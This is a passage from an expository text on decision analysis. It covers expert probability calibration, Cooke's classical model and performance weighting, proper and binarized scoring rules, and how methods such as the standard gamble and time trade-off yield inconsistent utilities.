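Cooke's full score also uses the middle value. The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities pᵢ of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Write sᵢ for the share of the N true values that fell into each interval. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, define the statistic

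2N · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

which is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large, which the analyst reads off a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. If ten true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 into the four intervals, the score is 0.83. If all ten fall inside the 90% ranges but above the middle values, the score is only 0.001, because the expert has guessed too low every time.

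### Overconfidence, and who avoids it

*Calibration of Probabilities*, a 1982 review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, collected the early experiments. Most people were overconfident, especially on hard questions. For example, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students for ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value. About a third of the true values fell outside the ranges, instead of the expected 2%. After the students saw their results and tried again, about a fifth still fell outside.

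The accuracy of experts' probabilities varied widely between professions. In a study of 1,531 patients with a cough, nine physicians estimated each patient's chance of having pneumonia. When their estimates were highest, at almost 90%, fewer than 20% of the patients had it. American weather forecasters, by contrast, were well calibrated. They had been giving probabilities of rain since 1965, and they learned within a day or so whether it had rained. An engineer whose machines break down once in ten years doesn't get such frequent feedback.

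Training can supply some of the missing feedback, but its effects are narrow. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people to give better calibrated probabilities. The improvement carried over modestly to several similar tasks but not at all to two others. About a third of the participants used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before any training.

*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) also gives a theoretical reason why feedback matters. Suppose 20 pumps have a new kind of seal, and an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that the design is faulty, in which case every pump will leak. The engineer should give each pump a 30% chance of leaking, but either all 20 will leak or none will, so the answers will look badly calibrated whatever happens. The problem would disappear if the engineer could see how the first pump turned out before judging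 the second. Without feedback, people should expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. Kadane and Lichtenstein still suspected that the overconfidence in earlier experiments was real.

Many of those experiments used students and general-knowledge questions. Cooke's database is closer to what a planner's experts do because it comes from elicitations that companies and governments paid for. In 2008 it held 67,001 judgements by 521 experts on 45 panels. The panels covered nuclear safety, volcanoes, dams and other subjects. Lin and Bier (2008) examined roughly 5,000 of the 90% ranges and found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, between experts and between questions in the same study.

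Colson and Cooke examined 33 later panels, most of which used ten calibration questions. Of the 320 experts, 233 had a calibration score below 0.05, whereas only about 16 would have scored that low by chance if all of them had been well calibrated. About a third scored below 0.0001. The data have since grown to 49 panels and 530 experts. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) report in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* that about three-quarters still score below 0.05.

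These scores measure how hard it is to explain the experts' misses by luck, not how far off the experts were. They also concern ranges for quantities, so they are indirect evidence about the yes-or-no probabilities in a Bayesian network. But they make it hard to assume that experience in a field brings good calibration. Experts' ranges are often centred closer to the true value than novices' ranges, but they are also narrower, so they can miss it just as often.

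### Anchors, memorable cases and base rates

Psychologists have traced some errors to anchoring, in which a person's estimate stays too close to a number they have just seen. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen the 10 and 45 among those who had seen the 65. An elicitor who opens a lottery question with "a 30% chance" may also be supplying an anchor.

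People also judge things to be common if examples come to mind easily, which Tversky and Kahneman called availability. They asked 152 people about five consonants, including K, that appear more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first. Because it is easier to think of words that start with these letters, 105 people said that most of the five were more common as the first letter. Similarly, an engineer may overestimate the chance of a spectacular breakdown because the last one is easy to remember.

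Base-rate neglect means failing to consider how common something is to begin with. In the 1970s, researchers asked 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Assuming the test detects every real case, about 51 people in 1,000 will test positive and only one of them is ill, so the answer is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 got this right, and the most common answer was 95%. Using a Bayesian network largely avoids this error, because the expert gives the base rate and the test's error rates separately and the program combines them.

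### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Experts may also have a reason to misstate their beliefs, such as wanting to look decisive or avoid blame. Rewarding accuracy can help, but one obvious scheme encourages experts to exaggerate their confidence. It gives an expert who states a probability q a reward of q if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't. An expert who believes the probability is 0.80 then expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 from stating 0.80, but 0.80 from stating 1.

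A proper scoring rule is one under which honesty gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the quadratic or Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, which penalises the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome. As a payment, it gives 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. For an expert who believes the probability is p, the expected payment is

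p · [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) · [1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The expert can influence only the last term, which is zero if q = p and reduces the expected payment otherwise. So the expert maximizes the expected payment by reporting q = p, whatever p is.

The incentive against small misstatements is weak, though. If an expert believes 0.80, answering 0.70 worsens the expert's expected score by only 0.01. The machine in the first section has a threshold of 0.04. If an engineer believes 0.06 and answers 0.03, the engineer's expected score worsens by only 0.0009, but the planner leaves the machine running, which adds 1,000 to the expected cost.

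The Brier score alone also can't reveal poor calibration. An expert who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss gets the same score whether 50 or all 100 of 100 tosses land heads. Colson and Cooke (2017) repeat this example in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* to explain why the classical model compares whole sets of answers with frequencies.

### How risk aversion spoils it

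The derivation assumed that the expert wants the highest average payment. A risk-averse person would give up some of the average for a more even result, and can do so by moving the answer towards 50%. Suppose the expert's utility is the square root of the payment and the belief is 0.80. The best answer is then the q that maximises

0.8 · √(1 − (1 − q)²) + 0.2 · √(1 − q²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 16(1 − q)³(1 + q) = q³(2 − q), so q is about 0.74.

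| Answer | Payment if it happens | Payment if not | Expected payment | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.840 | 0.904 |
| 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.836 | 0.907 |

The gain in utility is tiny, but the effect on a small probability can be serious. With the same utility function, an engineer who believes that a failure has a 3% chance should answer about 7.5%. A planner that stops the machine when the chance of failure exceeds 4% would then stop it when it should have left it running. The engineer's pay or reputation may also depend on whether the machine fails, which is another reason to shade the answer.

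### Paying in lottery tickets

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, proposed a way to remove the effect of risk aversion. The expert can win only one fixed prize, and their stated probability q determines the chance of winning it, which is 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. The organiser draws a random number between 0 and 1 and awards the prize if the squared error is smaller than that number.

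Write W for the overall chance of winning. The expert's expected utility is

W · U(prize) + (1 − W) · U(no prize)

so anyone who prefers the prize to nothing should make W as large as possible. W is the same expression as the expected payment in the original rule, and it is highest at q = p. The shape of the utility function no longer matters.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report a probability truthfully when doing so gives them the best chance of winning a prize. A computer chose a red or a blue urn at random, and the researchers told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that it was red, for instance 80%. Repeating that number gave the students the best chance of winning $8, and all of them were told that the most accurate answer would do so. Students who also saw the exact chance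 of winning for each answer gave a wrong number 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for students who didn't see those figures.

Most of the extra errors were towards 50%. If the chance of red is 80%, reporting 80% gives a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. This lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, because red is four times as likely as blue, but it is tempting because the 15 points gained on blue exceed the 5 lost on red. One student noticed that answering 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize with either urn and "mostly stuck to that".

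Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the cause, because the students' attitudes to risk did not predict who gave wrong answers. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced the error rate to 32.5%, still well above the rate for students who had seen no figures. Another group learned the figures gradually from feedback after each round, and their error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

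This distortion can change what researchers conclude. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on competition, in which men had been more confident than women of winning a tournament. The gap in stated confidence fell from 15 percentage points without the figures to 4 points with them, and was no longer statistically significant.

An organiser could promise that honesty pays and withhold the details, but Danz and colleagues were uneasy about asking people to trust a rule they cannot inspect. A short description of the procedure, without any winning chances, did nearly as well, with an error rate of 24.5%. Asking without payment may also be enough. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared complex payment schemes with unpaid questions online, and 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* reports that the schemes' theoretical advantages did not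 always lead to better data. The Pittsburgh error rates all come from questions whose answers the researchers had supplied. But when the students had to estimate the chance of red themselves, after seeing balls drawn from the urn, showing them the winning chances still drew their answers towards 50%, though less strongly.

### Should better experts count for more?

When several experts judge the same event, the planner has to combine their probabilities into one. Suppose three engineers put the chance of a machine failing at 1%, 3% and 11%, and that stopping the machine is justified at 5% but not at 2.8%. The plain average is 5%, so the planner should stop the machine. If the first two engineers have much better records and the weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the weighted average is 2.8%, and the planner should let it run.

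In the classical model, an expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst's software picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score. Calibration scores on a panel often differ by factors of thousands or more, and information scores by a factor of about three, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

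Colson and Cooke's 2018 paper describes a panel of nine experts who estimated the damage that invasive species cause in the Great Lakes. Their scores on 13 calibration questions ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. Weighting the experts equally gave a combined score of 0.044, while weighting them by performance, which gave weight to only two of them, scored 0.93. The two combinations gave similar middle estimates of the damage, but the equally weighted ranges were 34% wider on average.

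A review of six panels found that experts' ratings of one another matched years of experience and publications, but not performance on test questions. This suggests that reputation is a poor basis for the weights, even though using it would save analysts a lot of work.

### The dispute over new questions

Performance weights nearly always beat equal weights on the questions used to set them. They did so in 44 of the 45 early panels, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used the same questions and scoring formula as the weights. A planner needs to know whether the weights also help on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. To imitate that situation, researchers set the weights with some of the calibration questions and compare the combinations on the rest.

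| Analysis | Questions held back | Performance weights did better in |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen (2008) | One at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke (2008) | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke (2017) | A fifth | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues (2020) | A fifth | 42 of 49 studies, including the 33 |

Clemen's result could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng, who also held back one question at a time, found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

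Cooke replied that this procedure is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and exactly half the tosses come up heads. The two experts deserve equal weight, and their combined chance of tails is 50%. If the analyst holds back one toss that came up tails, heads are in the majority among the rest, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second and the combined chance of tails drops to 32%. The analyst then tests that forecast on the toss that came up tails. The objection is sound, but holding back more questions at once reduces the problem.

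The later results are strong evidence that performance weights score better than equal weights on Cooke's own measure, which multiplies calibration by information. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and calibration by itself was slightly worse. On the questions held back in the 49 studies, performance weights had an average calibration score of 0.43 and equal weights 0.54, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. In a study with ten questions, only two are left for the test, which is too few to expose most poor calibration. This affects both combinations, as Colson and Cooke note, but it also lets the width of the ranges count for more in the product. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both papers.

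Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to chance. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per panel, to create imaginary experts with no lasting differences in skill. If experts differed only by luck, a real panel's average calibration score would rank in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It ranked that high in 20, which shows that some experts are better at giving probabilities than others.

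Well-calibrated experts are hard to identify from a short test. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. In a study of ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues left out three of the 16 calibration questions at a time. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight went from none of the weight to all of it depending on which questions were left out.

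Cooke's weights may be safer without the optimised cut-off. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts with 20 calibration questions and tested the weighted combinations on 40 new questions. Weights without the cut-off scored 13% to 19% better than equal weights. With the cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the gain was small or zero. The simulation also showed that Cooke's score penalises well-calibrated experts too heavily if the questions are related, as with the 20 pumps.

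Outside Cooke's database, the evidence for performance weights is weaker. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) combined forecasts of US Covid cases and deaths, and found that the effect of performance weights on human forecasts depended on how the researchers filled in missing answers. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) studied surveys of inflation forecasts and used equal weights as its benchmark because they are hard to beat in practice.

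For quantities such as repair costs, how the analyst combines the experts' answers can matter more than the weights given to each expert. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the two probability distributions instead keeps some probability on both experts' ranges. It also limits the influence of one extreme answer. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200.

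Across 570 such forecasts, averaging the experts' middle values gave a typical error 1.46 times as large as taking the middle of their equally weighted distributions, and 1.65 times as large as taking the middle of their performance-weighted ones. These figures come from the same questions that set the weights, so they probably overstate the benefit of performance weighting. Even so, most of the improvement came from asking for ranges and averaging the distributions, which an elicitor can do without any test questions. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) analysed 40 panels of at least ten experts and found that larger panels tended to have larger average errors when their middle values were averaged. Cooke recommends looking for better experts instead of bigger crowds, although a few very large errors dominate the average errors.

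## How is a utility measured, and why do the methods disagree?

A utility describes what a person wants, so researchers can't check it against later events as they can a probability. They can ask the same person in two ways and see whether the numbers agree. The numbers would agree if people followed expected utility theory exactly, but in experiments since the 1970s they have often disagreed, sometimes by enough to change which action a planner recommends.

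### Four ways to ask

The standard gamble stays closest to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. An interviewer might ask a patient with severe arthritis, "A treatment will cure you completely with probability p, and otherwise you will die at once. At what value of p would you find it impossible to choose between the treatment and living with arthritis?" If full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, then

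U(arthritis) = p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

so a patient who can't choose at 90% has a utility of 0.90 for life with arthritis. Researchers also call this the probability-equivalent method, because the answer is a probability.

The certainty-equivalent method fixes the gamble and asks for a sure outcome: "You have a 50% chance of winning $10,000 and otherwise get nothing. What sure sum would be just as good?" Write C for the answer and p for the chance of winning. Then

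U(C) = p · U($10,000) + (1 − p) · U($0)

If the answer is $3,500 and the scale runs from 0 to 1, then $3,500 has a utility of 0.5. The interviewer can then ask about a 50% chance of $3,500 to find the sum with a utility of 0.25, and about an even chance of $3,500 or $10,000 to find the sum with a utility of 0.75. McCord and de Neufville (1986) point out in *Lottery Equivalents* that an error in the first answer carries over into the later ones.

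Health researchers often use the time trade-off, which involves no probabilities. They ask, "You will live for ten more years with arthritis and then die. How many years in full health would be just as good?" If x healthy years are as good as t years with the illness, the utility of the illness is x / t, so an answer of seven years gives 0.70. The formula assumes that a life twice as long is twice as good. If each year counts for 5% less than the one before, the first seven of ten years account for 75% of the total value, and the utility should be 0.75.

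Neither the time trade-off nor asking people to rate outcomes from 0 to 100 involves risk, so the results may not be the right numbers for calculating a gamble's expected utility. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, point out that even someone who maximises expected utility perfectly might give ratings that rank the outcomes correctly but space them wrongly.

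Their own method, the gamble trade-off, compares two gambles and works without anybody knowing the probabilities. Participants imagined that they had one of two diseases, without knowing which, and had to choose between two operations:

| | Disease 1 | Disease 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common operation | 5 years of life | 6 years of life |
| New operation | 2 years of life | Y years of life |

The question was, "For what Y are the two operations equally good?" The average answer was 11.3 years. The researchers then replaced the 6 with each participant's own answer and asked again, which gave an average of 17.0. Write p for the chance of disease 2. For someone who gives exactly these answers,

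p · [U(11.3) − U(6)] = (1 − p) · [U(5) − U(2)]

p · [U(17.0) − U(11.3)] = (1 − p) · [U(5) − U(2)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so the step from 6 to 11.3 years is worth as much as the step from 11.3 to 17.0, whatever p is. Two more rounds gave 23.1 and 31.5 years. If 6 years has a utility of 0 and 31.5 years a utility of 1, then 11.3, 17.0 and 23.1 years have utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The steps get longer, from 5.3 years to 8.4, because an extra year is worth less to someone who already expects many.

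The questions are harder than those of the other methods, and each answer determines part of the next question. Wakker and Deneffe had to drop 13 of their 54 participants. Nine had left questions unanswered or given answers that implied a shorter life was better. For the other four, no lifespan was long enough to make the last pair of operations equally attractive.

### The same person, different utilities

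The participants then answered questions of the other types about the same lifespans. For example, in the standard gamble they chose between a sure life of 11.3 years and an operation that would give them either 31.5 years or 6 years. On average, they found the two options equally attractive when the chance of 31.5 years was 54%, but the answer that matched the gamble trade-off would have been 25%.

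| Years of life | Utility from the gamble trade-off | Average standard-gamble answer |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 17.0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 23.1 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Of the 20 people who answered the standard gambles, 14 gave utilities that were too high for all three lifespans, and nobody gave utilities that were too low for all three. Results from certainty equivalents fell between those from the other two methods. The lifespan with a utility of 0.50 was 15.2 years using certainty equivalents, compared with 17.0 years using the gamble trade-off. In a second experiment, about investments, the standard gamble utilities were again too high (0.36, 0.56 and 0.79), but the certainty equivalents did not differ significantly from the gamble trade-off results. Wakker and Deneffe always asked the questions in the same order and nothing real was at stake, so tiredness or indifference may have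 affected the answers.

The choice of method also confounded earlier research. Fishburn and Kochenberger had pooled 30 published utility curves for money and concluded that people most often avoid risks above some target and seek them below it. Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, sorted the curves by method. Of the 17 curves from certainty equivalents, 16 showed risk-seeking below the target and 13 showed risk aversion above it. The 11 curves from standard gambles showed the opposite pattern, with 9 showing risk aversion below the target and 8 showing risk-seeking above it. The curves came from different people in different studies, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

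*Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1982) reports experiments on several choices an analyst has to make before asking any questions. Certainty equivalents generally gave more risk-seeking answers than standard gambles. The answers also depended on the probabilities and sums in the gamble, whether it mixed gains with losses, whether the person was taking on a risk or getting rid of one, and the story around the question. In theory, none of these should affect the answers.

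Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, made the test stricter by using each person's first answer in a second question. Suppose someone says that a sure $80 is as good as a 50% chance of $200. The interviewer later asks what chance of $200 would be as good as a sure $80. The only consistent answer is 50%, even for people who misjudge what a 50% chance is worth, because they face the same 50% both times. In all four experiments, people gave seriously inconsistent answers, for both gains and losses, in a pattern that random error could not explain. A follow-up, *Bias in Utility Assessments*, found that the direction of the bias depended on the gamble, and that showing people an explicit anchor could change the bias's size and direction.

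In health care, the standard gamble usually gives a higher utility than the time trade-off for the same illness. The arthritis patient who answered 90% to the gamble and seven years to the trade-off would be an example with a large gap. Discounting later years, as in the earlier calculation, would raise the time trade-off utility only from 0.70 to 0.75, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

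All of these comparisons depend on the formulas that turn answers into utilities. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found an inconsistency that does not depend on any formula. They gave people pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

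The 173 students in the first experiment chose the safe bet about half the time. In 83% of those cases, they then asked a higher price for the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they asked a higher price for the safe bet only 6% of the time. Careless answers would have produced reversals in both directions, and Lichtenstein and Slovic fitted an error model to the data that could not explain the imbalance.

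Students in the second experiment stated the most they would pay for each bet. This reduced the reversals, because buyers named much lower prices for the long shots. In the third, 14 students played for money on a roulette wheel, under rules that made it unprofitable to misstate a price. After a student named a selling price, the experimenter drew a counteroffer at random. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the price, the student received the counteroffer; otherwise, the student played the bet. A student who overstates the price risks keeping a bet they would rather have sold, and one who understates it risks selling for less than the bet is worth to them.

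The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists had made a mistake. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed 13 possible explanations for the reversals, including confusion, weak incentives, and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed experiments to rule out as many as they could. The reversals still occurred, and they were more common among students who had money at stake.

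| Experiment | Price named | Money at stake | Reversals after choosing the safe bet | Reversals after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, first | Selling | No | 83% | 6% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, second | Buying | No | 51% | 27% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, third | Selling | Yes | 56% | 11% |
| Grether and Plott, first group | Selling | No | 56% | 11% |
| Grether and Plott, second group | Selling | Yes | 70% | 13% |

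In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman looked for the source of the inconsistency by adding a third kind of question, a choice between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Somebody who prices a long shot at $16 but would rather have a sure $10 has overpriced it. About two-thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the long shot alone, and only a tenth came from circular preferences.

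The explanation is that people naming a price pay more attention to the amounts of money in the bet, because a price is also an amount of money. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought their participants started from the sum they could win and didn't lower it enough. A 99% chance of $4 needs hardly any adjustment, but a 33% chance of $16 needs a large one. In the first experiment, selling prices averaged $3.56 above the bets' average payoffs for the long shots and 7 cents below them for the safe bets.

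### Certainty, weighted probabilities and losses

Some of the disagreement comes from the special appeal of a sure thing, which Maurice Allais demonstrated in 1953. In a dollar version of his example, people make two choices:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

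Many people pick option 1 in the first choice and option 2 in the second. No utility function fits both. If the utility of nothing is 0, preferring the sure million means that U(1m) > 0.10 · U(5m) + 0.89 · U(1m), or 0.11 · U(1m) > 0.10 · U(5m). Picking option 2 in the second choice means the opposite, that 0.10 · U(5m) > 0.11 · U(1m). The second choice differs from the first only because an 89% chance of $1 million has been removed from both options, so the pattern violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition.

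Kahneman and Tversky called this the certainty effect, and in 1979 they reported a simpler case. Of 95 people, 80% preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. But 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, even though the second pair is the first with every chance divided by four. A standard gamble always compares a sure outcome with a risky one. If the person overvalues the sure outcome, they demand a higher chance of the best outcome before accepting the gamble, and the interviewer records too high a utility for the sure outcome.

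Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose, treats the certainty effect as part of a general distortion. People behave as if they replaced each probability p with a decision weight w(p). For gains, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of the theory used

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.61. If γ were 1, the weights would equal the probabilities.

| Stated probability | Decision weight |
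|---|---|
| 1% | 6% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 99% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% |

Raising a chance from 99% to 100% adds nine points to its weight. Lowering a chance from 100% to 80% reduces its weight by 39%, while lowering one from 25% to 20% reduces it by only 10%. This difference is why people in the 1979 experiment changed their minds.

McCord and de Neufville's lottery equivalents avoid the sure outcome by comparing two gambles. An interviewer might ask a patient what chance of full health is as good as a 50% chance of living with arthritis, with death the alternative in both gambles. If the answer is q, the utility of arthritis is q / 0.5. But this formula still assumes that the patient doesn't distort either probability. With the weights above, a patient whose true utility is 0.71 would answer about 26.5%, and the interviewer would record 0.53, which is 0.18 too low.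 The standard gamble would have recorded 0.90 for the same patient, which is 0.19 too high. In the gamble trade-off, the same weights appear in every question and cancel, just as the probabilities do.

Probability weighting cannot explain Hershey and Schoemaker's results, because each person faced the same probability twice. They proposed that people shift the point from which they measure gains and losses. Someone asked to price a 50% chance of $200 sees only a possible gain. But someone comparing that chance with a sure $80 may treat the $80 as already theirs, so the gamble becomes a gain of $120 or a loss of $80. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size (loss aversion), so they want better odds before accepting the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains.

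A patient answering a standard gamble may take life with arthritis as given and see death as a loss. In 2002 the health economist Han Bleichrodt used this to explain why the standard gamble gives higher utilities than the time trade-off. The distortions in the standard gamble combine to push utilities up, while those in the time trade-off partly offset each other. Patients dislike giving up years of life, which raises the result, but they also value distant years less, which lowers it.

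### Correcting an answer of 0.90

If the distortions are predictable, an analyst can try to undo them. The arthritis patient could not choose between living with the illness and a treatment that works 90% of the time. If the patient weights probabilities as Tversky and Kahneman estimated, then

U(arthritis) = w(0.90) = 0.90^0.61 / (0.90^0.61 + 0.10^0.61)^(1/0.61) = 0.938 / 1.318 = 0.71

The difference can change a planner's recommendation. Suppose an operation cures 80% of patients and kills the rest. The planner should advise against the operation if arthritis has a utility of 0.90, but recommend it if the utility is 0.71.

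Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, of expected utility, proposed correcting for loss aversion as well. If the patient takes life with arthritis as the starting point, the treatment offers a gain of 1 − U or a loss of U. When the two balance,

w⁺(p) · (1 − U) = 2.25 · w⁻(1 − p) · U

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights for gains and losses. For losses the 1992 estimate of γ was 0.69, which gives w⁻(0.10) = 0.17. Solving for U gives 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170) = 0.65.

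To test the idea, Bleichrodt and colleagues asked the same people for a series of gamble trade-offs, for certainty equivalents at five probabilities between 0.10 and 0.90, and for five standard-gamble probabilities. The correction removed the discrepancies between the standard gambles and the certainty equivalents. It works less well on Wakker and Deneffe's averages, where it changes the standard-gamble answers from 0.54, 0.70 and 0.88 to 0.31, 0.42 and 0.61, compared with 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 from the gamble trade-off. The first two are now much closer, but the third is too low by about as much as it was too high before. This comparison is only a rough check, because correcting an average is not quite the same as averaging corrected answers.

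Probability weighting also affects answers about small probabilities of large losses. The owner of the small workshop in the first section rated a loss of 48,000 as 49 times as bad as a loss of 2,000, which put the decision threshold at 0.02. Suppose that ratio came from a standard gamble, in which the owner found a sure loss of 2,000 exactly as bad as a 1-in-49 chance of losing 48,000. The decision weight of that chance is about 0.063, so the corrected ratio is about 16 and the threshold is about 0.06. If a machine has a 4% chance of failing, the planner should stop it under the raw ratio but leave it running under the corrected one.

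These parameters describe an average person and may not fit the patient the planner is advising. Tversky and Kahneman's numbers are medians from 25 graduate students who answered questions about money. Two other well-known estimates of γ, 0.56 and 0.71, would change the answer of 0.90 to 0.66 and 0.79. If a patient doesn't distort probabilities and isn't loss averse, their utility is 0.90, and correcting it would introduce an error of 0.19 or more. Bleichrodt and colleagues accept that it is better to discuss the inconsistencies with the person, and recommend the correction when that isn't possible. They argue that leaving the answer uncorrected also assumes parameter values, those for no probability weighting and no loss aversion, and that these values fit most people worse.

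A harder problem is that the corrected planner may recommend an operation the patient has said they would refuse. The correction is justified only if the patient would, on reflection, consider their answer a mistake. A patient who fears dying on the operating table may have thought about it carefully and still stand by their answer.

Some of the apparent probability weighting may also be noise. Wilcox (2016), in *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents*, showed that people who always maximise expected utility, but whose utility function varies from one occasion to the next, can give answers whose average looks like probability weighting. Suppose someone's utility for money is the square root of the sum on half of all days and its square on the other half. This person would value a 5% chance of $100 at $0.25 or $22.36, depending on the day. The average is about $11, which looks like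 overweighting a small probability. They would value a 95% chance at $90.25 or $97.47, and the average of about $94 looks like underweighting a large one. Correcting these answers for probability weighting would be a mistake, because this person does not distort the probabilities.

### Is there a utility to find?

Correcting an answer makes sense only if the person has a stable utility that the question failed to reveal. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often don't have one, and that they construct a preference when they face an unfamiliar question, using whatever the question makes prominent. Pricing a bet and choosing between two bets can therefore produce different preferences, neither of which is the true one.

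The interviews at the end of Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment give this some support. The researchers tried to persuade 11 students to remove their inconsistencies. If necessary, they showed how someone could sell a student the long shot at the student's own price, swap it for the safe bet the student preferred, buy that back for less, and start again. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about the trades. Two refused to change anything. One student said that pricing and choosing were "two different models" and that both were good enough for betting.

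Frederick, Levis and colleagues (2018), in *Valuing bets and hedges*, found a similar problem with attitudes to risk. Suppose a voucher pays $10 if a coin lands heads, and a cautious person values it at $4. Once they own it, a second voucher that pays $10 on tails would guarantee them $10, so they should value it at about $6. The more someone dislikes the risk, the less they should pay for the first voucher and the more they should pay for the second. But people who offered more for one tended to offer more for the other, and many would not pay the average payoff of $5 for either. No single utility curve for money can describe someone who undervalues both a risk and the voucher that would remove it.

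Charles Plott disagreed, proposing in 1996 that people do have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to discover them, so their answers to an unfamiliar question asked once are a poor guide. The best evidence comes from markets. Collins and James (2015) recount that preference reversals persisted despite Grether and Plott's changes to the experiment, but that Cox and Grether reduced them in 1996 in experiments where people priced bets in repeated auctions. Other experimenters carried out the trades that Lichtenstein and Slovic had only described, and most participants stopped reversing their preferences after losing money a few times.

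These people may not have discovered what they wanted. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden reported in 2003 that bids in repeated auctions drifted towards the prices participants had seen in earlier rounds. If people copy the market price, their answers will become more consistent without reflecting their own preferences any better. People who lose money on a reversal also learn to avoid reversals, which they can do by changing either the price they state or the choice they make.

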